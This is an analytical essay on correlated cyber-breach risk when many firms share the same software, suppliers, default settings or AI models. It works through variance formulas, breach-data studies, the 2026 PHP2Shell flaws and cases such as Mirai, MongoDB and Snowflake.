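# Correlated failures when many organizations share the same weak default: software, suppliers and foundation models

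## What correlated failure is and why breaches might cluster

Correlated failure is when several organizations fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Insurers see this with floods, which can damage many houses in a valley at once. In computing, it can happen because organizations run the same software, keep the same factory settings and depend on the same suppliers, so a single weakness can breach or halt many of them at once. Many products now also run on the same small number of large AI models.

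A *breach* happens when an outsider gets into an organization's systems or data without permission. The outsider may get in through a *vulnerability*, which is a software flaw that an attacker can use, or through a weak *default setting*, which is a configuration that a product starts with and keeps unless someone changes it. A product with no vulnerabilities can still ship with a password that everybody knows. The outsider may also get in through a *supplier*, which is any company whose software or service the organization depends on.

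Several organizations can fail together through a *common cause*, meaning one event or weakness that affects each of them directly, or through *contagion*, in which the failure passes from one to the next. *A New Approach to Quantifying, Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* (Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, 2020) gives an example of each. In February 2019 hackers wiped the servers and backups of VFEmail, a small email provider, and its US customers simultaneously lost up to twenty years of data. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries within about a day. WannaCry also involved a common cause, because it could spread only to computers that shared one unrepaired flaw.

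A *monoculture* is a population in which most members use the same product, model or method. The word comes from farming, and the security specialist Dan Geer and colleagues applied it to Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers in a 2003 report.

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and reused in many products, directly or after further training. In *fine-tuning*, a company trains the finished model further on examples from its own field. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on a large one's. Many customers do neither, and their software instead sends text over the internet to a model on the developer's computers and receives a reply. Each arrangement could cause firms to fail together in a different way. A fine-tuned copy may keep the original model's weaknesses, a distilled model may pick up errors from the model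 it was trained on, and customers of one developer lose service together when that developer's computers stop. Insurers call the general problem accumulation risk, meaning that one cause produces losses at many policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates the accumulation risk from AI as low or manageable for now, but expects that to change quickly as firms come to depend on a few model providers.

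### The same average, a different spread

Take 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. The expected number of breaches is 10, and it stays 10 whether the firms have nothing in common or everything. What changes is the spread around 10. Write $n$ for the number of firms, $p$ for each firm's yearly chance and $r$ for the correlation between any two firms, which is 0 if a breach at one tells you nothing about the other and 1 if they always suffer breaches in the same years. Each firm contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total. Each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of firms contributes a further $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding these up gives

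$$\text{Var}(N) = n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\,r].$$

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is about 3 breaches at $r=0$, about 10 at $r=0.01$ and about 32 at $r=0.1$. A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice between two firms, but each firm is correlated with 999 others, so the bracket grows from 1 to almost 11.

One way to get $r=0.01$ is for every firm to face a 2% chance of a breach in half of all years, chosen at random, and no chance in the others. One way to get $r=0.1$ is for no firm to suffer a breach for ten years or so, and then for about 109 firms to suffer breaches in a single year. The same average and the same $r=0.1$ could also come from about eight breaches in an ordinary year and nearly 500 roughly once in 240 years. Someone who kept records for fifteen years in that last case would most likely see no sign of correlation. *Cloud failure and cyber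 insurance* (2026) raises this difficulty for insurers, whose portfolio can look diversified under ordinary losses and still be badly exposed to the failure of one shared technology.

So $p$ and $r$ need separate attention, because a single decision can lower one and raise the other. Suppose all 1,000 firms switch to the same, better security product. Each firm's chance of a breach, $p$, falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the correlation, $r$, rises from 0 to 0.1. The average number of breaches falls from 10 to 5, while the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 22. The switch is sensible for each firm, but it makes a very bad year much more likely.

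Adding more firms does not fix this. Without correlation, going from 1,000 firms to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from about 31% of the average to 10%, which is why insurance works. At $r=0.01$, it falls only from 104% to 100% and can hardly fall further. The correlation that matters here is across firms. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes it from correlation inside one firm, as when a worm infects every computer in the building. Such a worm is a disaster for the firm but does not by itself change $r$.

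### What the breach records show

The usual benchmark for independence is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and at a steady rate. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested this model against 2,253 US breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that lists breaches made public since 2005. The daily counts varied far more than a Poisson process would produce (P = 8×10⁻¹⁰). A negative binomial distribution, which arises when the rate varies at random, fitted them well.

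The Clearinghouse counts lost laptops and accidental disclosures as breaches, and these outnumber deliberate theft nearly two to one. When Edwards and colleagues fitted the careless and malicious incidents separately, both followed a negative binomial distribution. A shared software flaw can't explain why lost laptops cluster, so something else must cause at least some of the clustering in the data. Edwards and colleagues suggest that firms may time their announcements for Fridays or the day before a holiday. They also suggest that different organizations and attackers have different rates, but this can't explain the clustering by itself, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, however much the individual rates differ. The total varies more than a Poisson count only if the rates change over time, as they would if a group of attackers were busy in some weeks and idle in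 others.

Breaches also have a memory. In a Poisson process this month's count is no guide to next month's. Boumezoued, Hillairet and Bessy-Roland, in *Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, a conference talk of 2019, regressed each month's count on the previous month's for 8,871 US breaches and found a clear dependence, much stronger among attacks of one type or organizations of one type. To describe it they used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while:

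$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 + \sum_{T_i<t} m\,e^{-\delta (t-T_i)}.$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the rate of new breaches at time $t$, $\lambda_0$ is a constant background rate, and each past breach at time $T_i$ adds a jump of size $m$ that fades at speed $\delta$. The ratio $m/\delta$ is the average number of further breaches that one breach sets off directly. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020), the published version of the work, reports that such models capture both self-excitation and interactions between types of breach and types of target.

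"Sets off" should not be taken literally, because the model's coefficients show only that one series tends to move before another. In the 2019 fit, hacking incidents "triggered" thefts and losses of equipment, while the reverse effect was practically zero. It is hard to see how a hacked server at one company could cause a laptop to be stolen from another.

In *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) point out that the observed autocorrelation is also consistent with a Cox process, in which a random rate common to all firms rises and falls and no breach influences any other. Contagion and changes in a shared rate can therefore produce the same pattern of breach dates.

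Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, tried to separate the effect of earlier attacks from that of newly published vulnerabilities. They extended the standard Hawkes model so that each new vulnerability, like each attack, raises the attack rate for a while. In simulated data where each attack set off 0.71 others on average, a model that ignored the outside events estimated 1.04. They also used real attacks from Hackmageddon, a public log of notable cyberattacks worldwide. For 2021, the standard model gave an estimate of 0.61, which fell to 0.36 when they included every moderately serious vulnerability in the US government's national database. Under this fit, earlier attacks account for about 2.5 of the roughly seven attacks a day, newly published vulnerabilities for 2.0 and the background rate for 2.4.

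This is weaker evidence than it looks that part of the apparent contagion is really common cause. When Boumezoued and colleagues used only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, the figure fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56. If shared flaws drove the clustering, this short list should have had the most effect. The larger drop came only with the full database, which gains nearly 50 entries a day, most of which attackers may never have used. A pattern shared by the attack log and the vulnerability database, such as fewer entries at weekends, might produce the same drop. The log also grew from 1,310 attacks in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022, and in a growing series each month resembles the next whether or not attacks are contagious.

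*Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026), a statistics paper, uses the Clearinghouse data as a test case. It divides US breaches into 20 categories (five sectors by four kinds of breach) and marks which categories had at least one breach in each of 772 weeks from 2005 to 2019. Hacking and accidental disclosure at medical organizations had a fitted correlation of 0.45 over the whole period, but nearly all of that came from rates that drifted together over the years. Once the model allowed each category its own slow trend, no pair had an average correlation above about 0.07.

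The remaining correlations were small, mostly around 0.01 to 0.03, but 169 of the 190 pairs were positively correlated. Together, these correlations made the variance of the weekly total 33% higher than it would be if the categories were independent. The formula above gives a similar figure for 20 categories. With an average correlation of about 0.016, it multiplies the variance by $1+19\times0.016$, an increase of about 30%. Breaches of the same kind in different sectors were more strongly correlated than breaches of different kinds in the same sector. The strongest correlation was between lost devices at businesses and lost devices at medical organizations, which again does not look like the result of a software flaw, though one laptop stolen from a contractor with several clients could cause it.

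### Rival explanations

Breaches cluster, then, modestly once trends are out of the way. At least seven things could be responsible, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What one would see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| A shared flaw | Victims run the affected product and similar firms without it escape. Breaches start soon after attackers learn of the flaw and thin out as firms install the fix. |
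| A shared setting | Victims left the default in place. Firms that run the same product but changed the setting escape. |
| A shared supplier | Victims are customers of one company, whatever else they run, and customers of its rivals escape. |
| Spread from firm to firm | Each later victim has a connection to an earlier one. Unconnected firms with the same software escape. |
| The same gang | Victims run different products, but the intruders' tools and ransom demands match. The run ends when the gang breaks up. |
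| The same industry | Breaches rise across one sector, among firms with different products and suppliers and at the hands of different attackers. |
| Waves of disclosure | Clusters appear in the dates of announcement and vanish when one counts by date of intrusion. |

The last three need no shared technology and have decent support. Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025) review the research on attackers in *The economics of cyber risk* and report that attackers pick targets by size and industry, that they share knowledge of vulnerabilities, and that a successful breach can make an attacker more capable against the next target. This would produce the clustering that a Hawkes model is built to detect, even with no infection passing between victims. An industry that is always attractive to attackers has a higher $p$, and its breaches will look crowded on a chart by sector, but $r$ rises only if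 the danger to the whole sector goes up and down together.

The gang explanation also makes epidemic models difficult to interpret. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) treats firms as susceptible, infected or recovered, and fits the model to attacks between May and July 2024 by LockBit, a ransomware group that locks victims' files until they pay. One group working through a list of targets could produce a similar curve without any victim infecting another. The model assumes contagion, so its fit is not evidence of it. The paper cites a count of 7,515 publicly reported ransomware attacks in 2025 by up to 124 groups, or around 60 victims per group, so a busy month for a few gangs would noticeably raise the total.

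Whether breaches appear to cluster depends partly on how analysts count them. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) notes that an analyst can record a breach at a common supplier as one event or as a set of dependent events at its clients. The correlated failure appears as a cluster only if the analyst records the client events separately. Reporting delays also leave a database with too few breaches in its most recent months.

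Most of the patterns in the table depend on which organizations escaped a breach, but lists of breaches contain only victims. They also seldom record what the victims were running. Boumezoued and colleagues set the Clearinghouse data aside because its descriptions of hacking incidents do not specify whether the intruder used a software flaw. Gandal and colleagues had more suitable data on the vulnerabilities, precautions and incidents of 990 small and midsize British firms, including firms with no incident. But their data cover a single moment, so they can relate a firm's weaknesses only to its own chance of a breach, $p$. Estimating $r$ would require following the same firms over several years and recording the dates of intrusions.

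## One software flaw in many firms

Somebody finds a flaw in a program that thousands of firms run. The finder may be an employee of the company that makes the program, an outside researcher who reports the flaw, or a criminal who keeps it secret. Once the company learns of the flaw, it publishes a *patch*, replacement code that removes it. Attackers can then use the patch to locate the flaw. One of them writes an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to get in, and sends short requests to millions of internet addresses to find machines that still seem to run the old version. Firms that haven't installed the patch suffer breaches within the same few weeks, although none of them infected another.

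Some firms are always running unpatched software. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) cites industry surveys in which the average company uses about 110 applications and takes 12 days to organize the installation of one patch across its machines. In another survey, only 10% of organizations had dealt with all their known vulnerabilities within a year of first checking for them. A hospital may be unable to shut a system down for an update. Other firms depend on a program whose maker has gone out of business, so they will receive no patch.

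### When an attack pays

An exploit costs about the same to write whether it will work on ten firms or ten thousand. For an attacker who wants money, the attack is worthwhile if

$$N \times u \times g > C,$$

where $N$ is the number of users of the product, $u$ the share who haven't patched when the attack comes, $g$ the average gain per victim and $C$ the cost of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and running the attack. Suppose that 5% of users are unpatched, each victim yields $1,000 and the attack costs $100,000. A product with 10,000 users then yields $500,000 and is worth attacking. A product with 1,000 users yields $50,000 and is not. The break-even point is 2,000 users.

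Dividing both sides by $g$ gives $N \times u > C/g$. The left side is the number of victims, which has to exceed 100 in this example. A criminal with these costs will either not attack or breach more than 100 firms through the same flaw, so the victims come in clusters even though nothing spreads between them. The same calculation applies to anything an attacker can make once and reuse, including a transferable attack, which is an input made to break one AI model that also breaks others.

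The condition is crude. Each additional victim takes some work, and a gang can negotiate only so many ransoms at once, so $g$ probably falls as the number of victims grows. A spy might also pay $100,000 to get into a single ministry. But for ordinary crime, the condition shows why each user's risk depends on the number of users.

It also helps to work out what a shared flaw does to the two quantities from the last section, each firm's yearly chance of a breach, $p$, and the correlation between firms, $r$. Let $q$ be the chance that an attack on the product comes in a given year, and suppose that firms fall behind on patches independently of one another. Then $p = qu$. The chance that two given firms both suffer a breach is $qu^2$, which is more than the $q^2u^2$ that independence would give, and the correlation works out as

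$$r = \frac{u(1-q)}{1-qu}.$$

If an attack comes one year in five and 5% of firms are unpatched, $p$ is 1% and $r$ is about 0.04. Among 10,000 firms, about 500 are breached in a year with an attack and none in other years. Patching fast enough to halve the unpatched share cuts $p$ to 0.5% and $r$ to about 0.02.

### From monoculture to market concentration

The first arguments against software monoculture were about worms, which spread by themselves, and only later ones were about attackers' profits. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues published *CyberInsecurity* in 2003, when Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. They argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if the target is unique and indispensable, like the computer behind an emergency phone line, or if the attack cascades from machine to machine. A country can assign its best specialists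 to protect a few unique targets, but not millions of home and office computers with inexpert owners. Nimda and Slammer, two worms of the early 2000s, spread through such computers because nearly all of them had the same flaws, so the worms' writers did not have to guess much about the next machine.

A spare computer protects against a random fault, but if it has the same flaw as the original, the same attack works on it too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a different kind of computer helps against such an attack, and they wanted governments to break the monoculture.

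Their report makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first, about $p$, is that Windows had too many flaws because Microsoft tightly integrated its programs into the operating system to stop customers from leaving, which made the whole too complex. The second, about $r$, is that almost everyone's having the same flaws was dangerous in itself, which would hold even if Windows had fewer flaws than its rivals. The report supports both claims with examples and an analogy with farming, but few measurements. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had argued against Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, though it stated that the authors reached their conclusions independently.

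In 2005 Geer framed the problem as a choice between escaping monoculture and accepting it but managing it well. In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) extended the argument from Microsoft to large platforms and providers of every kind. They separately considered how concentration changes the chance of an attack on an organization, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

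Geer and colleagues argue that concentration mostly moves the chance of attack from one group to another. For years criminals wrote malware for Windows and left Macs alone, and they think economics explains much of this, even if Macs were no more secure. They report a 2008 model by Adam O'Donnell in which the two systems are equally vulnerable and attackers have no reason to write Mac malware until Macs have at least one-sixth of the market. This figure follows if antivirus programs protect 80% of Windows computers and no Macs. When Macs have a one-sixth share, the unprotected Windows computers are a fifth of the other five-sixths, which is also one-sixth of the market, so the two targets are equally attractive. This is the attacker's condition applied to two products when the attacker has time for only one. Users of the smaller product get some protection from the larger one, which they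 would lose if attackers had time for both.

The evidence is mixed on whether relying on a large provider makes a successful attack more likely. Large providers often defend their customers better than the customers could defend themselves. An antivirus company with many users sees more new malware, and Geer and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products blocked 62% of malware at first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. But attackers target large providers more often, and a provider that repels 99.9% of attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent attempts.

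When a large provider does fail, Geer and colleagues expect far more damage than in a dispersed system. Together, these effects mean that a customer of a big provider may well have a lower $p$ than before and a higher $r$ with the provider's other customers. Geer and colleagues chose their cases largely because the data were rich, and they do not claim that concentration always has these effects.

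### Flaws at suppliers and attacks on their customers

Ottonello and Rizzo tested the link on a large scale by matching flaws found between 2006 and 2023 to the companies that sold the software, and those companies to their customers. The flaws came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that collects flaws from researchers. Together, the two lists covered 66 software companies, with an average of about 14 flaws each and 332 for Microsoft. The researchers identified customers using a commercial database of business relationships, built mainly from public filings, and found an average of 58 per software company and 742 for Microsoft.

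They compiled 785 attacks on listed US firms from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, Hackmageddon, another public incident database and newspaper reports. They looked up the cause of each attack by hand and, where possible, linked it to a specific flaw.

In their main test, Ottonello and Rizzo check whether a firm suffers more attacks in the quarter after a flaw appears at one of its software suppliers. The regression compares each firm with itself over time, removes effects common to all firms in a quarter, and controls for size, profitability, debt and the previous year's attacks. Exposure to a flaw raised the number of attacks by 0.106 standard deviations (t = 4.41). The rise was 0.187 (t = 5.75) for attacks they could trace to a flaw, and they found no significant effect on all other attacks.

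If each of the 785 attacks fell in a different one of the sample's 81,125 quarterly observations, about one firm in a hundred would be attacked each quarter. A rise of 0.106 standard deviations would add roughly one more per hundred, so by this rough estimate exposure doubles the rate.

Ottonello and Rizzo ran two tests of whether flaws and attacks go together only because careless firms buy from careless suppliers. First, they repeated the analysis with only minor flaws, which score below 7 on the usual ten-point severity scale. Minor flaws are also a sign of a careless supplier, so they should predict attacks if carelessness is the explanation, but they did not. Second, they randomly reassigned the dates of the flaws 1,000 times. The effect with the real dates fell outside the range produced by the shuffled dates (p-value of 0.000), so lasting differences between firms can't account for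 the result.

They also tested whether the size of the supplier matters, as the attacker's condition predicts, by adding up the attacks on all of each supplier's customers. A flaw raised this total by 0.038 standard deviations (their introduction gives 0.031), and the increase was 0.015 larger for a supplier whose market share was one standard deviation higher. This extra effect appeared only for attacks that they had traced to flaws. Some of it is unavoidable, since a larger supplier has more customers to attack. But Ottonello and Rizzo report the same conclusion from an analysis of individual customers, which suggests that a popular supplier also raises each customer's chance of an attack. A flaw in a popular product would then worsen both $p$ and $r$.

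The way Ottonello and Rizzo measure market share weakens the size result. They use the stock-market value of a supplier's customers, so a "large" supplier is partly one that sells to large firms. Abrardi and colleagues' review of the research found that attackers prefer large firms. The press is also more likely to report attacks on large firms.

The size of the main effect is also unreliable. The study judges a firm's exposure by its suppliers, without data on which products the firm runs or whether it had patched them. A firm that buys only a database from Microsoft counts as exposed to a flaw in Windows, while only 742 of the 3,875 customers appear in the data as customers of Microsoft. It is hard to believe that the rest had no Microsoft software. Errors of this sort usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they don't undermine the finding itself.

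The CISA list is a more serious problem. CISA adds a flaw because attackers have used it, so some link between listed flaws and attacks is built in. CISA started the list only in 2021 and added older flaws in hindsight. If a gang breaks into several customers of a supplier, investigators may discover the flaw because of the break-ins, and more victims may come to light in the following quarter. Controlling for the previous year's attacks on the same firm can't rule this out, because the first victims may be other firms. Shuffling the dates can't either, since the real dates would still line up with the gang's campaign. In that case the flaw would still be a common cause of the attacks, but its publication would not have set them off.

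Ottonello and Rizzo estimate a flaw's effect on $p$ for a single firm, but not $r$. Their results bear on $r$ indirectly, because a flaw raises the danger for all of a supplier's customers in the same quarter. They also repeated the analysis for whole industries, where one firm's misfortune might have prompted its competitors to improve their defenses, canceling out the effect. The number of flaws affecting an industry's firms still predicted attacks on that industry, with an effect about as large as for single firms. However, the sample contains only listed US companies and leaves out the small firms that tend to patch slowly.

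Investors seem to overlook this kind of exposure. When a flaw became public, the software company's shares lost 0.22% to 0.27% within three days, relative to the return predicted from the market's movements. Its customers' shares did not react in those three days, but did 0.6% to 0.8% worse over the following quarter. When a flaw led to an attack on a customer, that customer's shares fell by 1.1% to 1.3% within three days. Ottonello and Rizzo conclude that investors understand bad news about a company but are slow to work out who its customers are. An insurer also has to identify those customers to know how many of its policyholders share a flaw.

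### Code inside other code

A list of suppliers also leaves out much of what firms share. Programmers usually build products on *libraries*, ready-made code for common jobs such as encryption or reading a file, and these libraries depend on others. Two firms can buy products from rival suppliers and still have the same flaw, because both suppliers used the same library. In 2014 this happened with Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library.

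*Vulnerability Webs* (Fritz, Georg and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,897 such dependencies among 16,102 Python projects. It modeled how developers choose what to depend on and found that the choice has a negative externality. A developer who adds a library saves work and accepts some risk, but also passes that risk to everyone who builds on their code, without having to compensate them.

They then modeled flaws as infections spreading along dependencies. In the model, protecting the libraries picked out by popular simple rules, such as how many projects use them, did little to reduce the risk to the system as a whole. AI-assisted coding did reduce it, because developers could write a function themselves instead of depending on someone else's.

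I would not rely on that last result without knowing how similar the replacements are. Code that each developer writes separately reduces shared exposure only if it doesn't contain the same mistakes, and many developers now use the same few AI models to write it. The infection model also covers only how flaws spread between pieces of software. The number of firms breached also depends on whether anyone writes an exploit.

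### PHP, October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites, which makes it one of the largest monocultures in computing. It is also built into products that few buyers would associate with PHP. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) lists several from Cisco, including a gateway for secure sign-in, and from Oracle, including backup software.

In October 2026 the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, fixed two flaws that were more than a decade old. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. Whittaker (2026) recounts their history in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. Researchers noticed the bugs in 2024 but could not turn them into an attack, so nobody fixed them. Earlier in 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits.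 Calif told the foundation, and for months the two prepared the largest web-hosting companies to install the fixes before the public release on October 21.

The flaws did not stay completely secret. The first attempts to use them came on October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and details leaked publicly on October 20. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on the day of the release. With millions of servers unpatched and the details public, a wave of breaches seemed likely.

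A wave of confirmed breaches didn't come in the first days. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives the best explanation, using data from the security company's sensors on customers' servers. Between October 21 and 25, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit the flaw from 1,187 internet addresses, and CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed breach. Half the addresses sent a single request, but the known techniques need several requests to the same server. Only 24 addresses sent ten or more to one sensor.

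On October 22, 405 new scanning addresses appeared within five hours. Of these, 72% had attacked React2Shell, an earlier flaw in a popular web-programming tool, during the previous 90 days. Somebody evidently turned an existing fleet of machines on a new target for a morning and then stopped. The number of addresses attacking React2Shell itself had grown 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

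In CrowdSec's view, the missing piece was a public exploit that worked reliably on a PHP server with default settings. Hundreds of supposed exploits were circulating, nearly all of them useless. One got past a standard memory protection, but only on a single version of PHP in one setup. The $N$ in the attacker's condition is the number of users on whom the exploit works, which can be far below the number who have the flaw. The same exploit may not work on every server with the flaw, even if the servers differ only in version and configuration.

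Whittaker gives two reasons for the escape, that the flaws were hard to exploit and that the large hosts patched early. In the condition, the difficulty raised $C$ and the early patching lowered $u$. The attackers' behavior supports the first reason more directly, since many tried but few had a working tool. The second reason favors concentration, because one hosting company can protect thousands of customers' sites with a single round of updates, which no campaign of reminders to thousands of separate firms could match.

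Later evidence has changed the picture only slightly. CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26, and Alspach reports that a researcher had recorded successful intrusions on decoy servers. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. By October 28, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 414 attacking addresses and two successful attacks, both from the same address and against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable.

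On November 19 the PHP project fixed 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Bar (2026) warned in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* that October's defensive measures did not cover all of them, but had seen no attacks on the new flaws by that date. One of the fixes completed an incomplete October repair, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. On December 3 Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

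I lean toward calling this an emergency, because most of what protected PHP's users could disappear quickly. Intruders can also stay hidden for months, so the lack of confirmed breaches is weaker evidence than it seems. PHP 8.1 and earlier versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and small firms without security staff will be slow to update newer versions. For these servers $u$ will stay high, and one reliable published exploit would put them all in danger in the same week.

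### If flaws become cheap to find

The PHP case suggests that AI is lowering $C$. Flaws that experts had set aside as unusable in 2024 became working exploits two years later, so the saving applies to exploiting flaws, which is harder, as well as to finding them. Whittaker does not say how much the work cost Calif, and the numbers that follow are only illustrations.

Suppose the cost of an attack in the earlier example falls from $100,000 to $10,000. The break-even point drops from 2,000 users to 200, so the product with 1,000 users becomes worth attacking. The smallest profitable attack hits just over 10 firms instead of just over 100. Cheap exploits therefore add many small clusters and remove the protection that software gets from being obscure. They also weaken O'Donnell's one-sixth threshold, which depends on attackers having to choose between Windows and Macs.

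Attacking a product with 10,000 users was already profitable, so a lower cost does not change whether the attack is worthwhile. It does make usable flaws more common. If attacks come in four years out of five instead of one in five, with 5% of firms unpatched as before, each firm's $p$ rises from 1% to 4%, while $r$ falls from about 0.04 to about 0.01. The lower correlation is not reassuring, because it results only from a year with 500 breaches becoming normal.

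How quickly exploits arrive could matter more than price. The 5% in these examples is the share of firms that have still not patched when the exploit arrives. If AI can turn a published patch into an exploit within two days, and the average company takes 12 days to install the patch, that share might be 50%. With an attack one year in five, $p$ would then be 10% and $r$ about 0.44, and a bad year would bring 5,000 breaches instead of 500.

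Defenders have the same tools, and so far in the PHP case they have been ahead. Researchers found and reported the October flaws, and once a flaw is patched, attackers can no longer use it on updated machines. The bottleneck is repairing the flaws and installing the patches. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, and each new patch goes to firms that were already behind on the old ones.

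Easier discovery of flaws may also shorten the quiet period in which the large hosts could patch first. Whittaker mentions that attackers could have got their head start in October by stealing the details or by finding the flaws independently. If they found the flaws independently, this will happen more often as more people use similar models to search the same old code. A software maker that keeps a flaw secret for months while preparing the large hosts will then be putting everyone else at greater risk.

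## Weak settings that ship as the default

Some products are easy to break into while working exactly as designed, so a firm that installs every patch on the day it comes out can still share a weakness with thousands of others. For example, a database may accept connections from anyone on the internet without a password. Researchers have no bug to report, because the maker chose that setting, usually so that new users could get started within minutes. Makers of AI tools now face the same choice.

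A weak default setting is cheaper to attack than a flaw and stays useful to attackers for longer. In the attacker's condition, $N \times u \times g > C$, the cost $C$ no longer includes writing an exploit. A factory password is often printed in the manual, so $C$ is little more than the cost of scanning the internet. The share $u$ becomes the share of customers who left the setting unchanged, and there is no patch release after which it starts to fall.

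### How much a default decides

Suppose a product has 10,000 customers and ships with a weak setting that 60% of them keep. Then 6,000 are open to attack. If the maker ships the same product and options with the safe setting as the default, and 10% of customers switch it off, only 1,000 are open to attack. Assume those 1,000 would also have kept the weak setting. Then 4,000 customers are safe under either default, 1,000 are exposed under either, and the default determines whether the remaining 5,000 are exposed. The maker's choice of default is therefore a common cause of exposure for those 5,000.

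The formulas for a shared flaw also apply here if $u$ is the share of customers with the weak setting. If an attack occurs one year in five, each customer's yearly chance of a breach, $p$, is 12% with the weak default and 2% with the safe one. The correlation between customers, $r$, is about 0.55 with the weak default and about 0.08 with the safe one.

The change made the customers more alike. The share with the same setting rose from 60% to 90%, yet $r$ fell, because sharing a setting makes breaches cluster only if the setting lets attackers in. But as with a shared security product, a way around the one protection would expose all 9,000 customers at once.

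### Factory passwords and open databases

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over home routers, internet cameras and video recorders by logging in to them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how it spread. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found one that answered on Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine remotely. It then tried ten logins from a built-in list of 62 common factory usernames and passwords. If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, which installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too.

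The Mirai botnet infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then stayed at 200,000 to 300,000. A list of 62 logins was enough because manufacturers typically use one password for a whole product line. The botnet briefly peaked at about 600,000 devices, but only after a variant had added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, so that figure overstates how many devices were infected through factory passwords alone.

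On October 21, 2016, devices infected with Mirai flooded Dyn with traffic. Many websites relied on Dyn to direct visitors to their servers, and Twitter, Netflix and others were hard to reach for parts of the day. Most owners of the infected cameras noticed nothing, so they had little reason to change the password even if they knew how. Some couldn't change it because the maker had fixed it in the device's software, which is closer to a flaw than to a default setting. Some governments have since banned shared factory passwords.

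MongoDB, a popular free database program, did not ask for a password unless an administrator turned that feature on. Older versions also accepted connections from any address by default. In early 2015, researchers in Germany found nearly 40,000 MongoDB databases open to the internet. Around the turn of 2017, criminals began wiping such databases and leaving notes that demanded a few hundred dollars in bitcoin. A count kept by the security researchers Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan rose from about 2,000 databases to more than 27,000 in roughly a week. Several gangs attacked the same databases and replaced each other's notes, so a victim could easily pay someone who had never held the data.

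For nearly two years, then, tens of thousands of organizations shared a publicly known weakness and little happened.

MongoDB's makers replied that the manual explained how to secure the program, and that their most popular installation packages had accepted only local connections since 2014. The change did not apply to databases that were already running. New databases still required no password by default, even when an administrator opened them to the network, perhaps to connect a website.

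### The Snowflake thefts of 2024

In 2024, a group of criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customer accounts at Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyze their data. The group copied the data and threatened to publish it. By June, Cybersecurity Dive reported, Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant had notified about 165 potentially exposed customers. Snowflake had 9,822 customers at the time.

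The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. According to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, Mandiant found that about 80% of the accounts had a history of stolen logins, some taken as far back as 2020, and that some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. In each successful theft, the stolen password still worked, the customer had not restricted sign-ins to trusted locations, and the account did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

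All three conditions had to hold at once, which helps explain why under 2% of Snowflake's customers were victims, and not 60%. Mirai's operators could log in with the manufacturer's default password, but the Snowflake attackers needed a stolen password for each customer.

Those losses were independent accidents. One contractor downloaded the wrong program in 2020, and another at an unrelated company did so in 2022. A second factor would have made most of the stolen passwords useless, but without one they kept working for years and accumulated, until one group collected them and tried them within a few months. In this way, a weak default can turn independent accidents into correlated breaches.

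If 1.7% of customers have this combination of weaknesses and a campaign happens one year in five, $r$ is only about 0.013. Across 9,822 customers, even that small correlation makes the standard deviation of the yearly number of breaches more than 11 times what it would be if breaches were independent.

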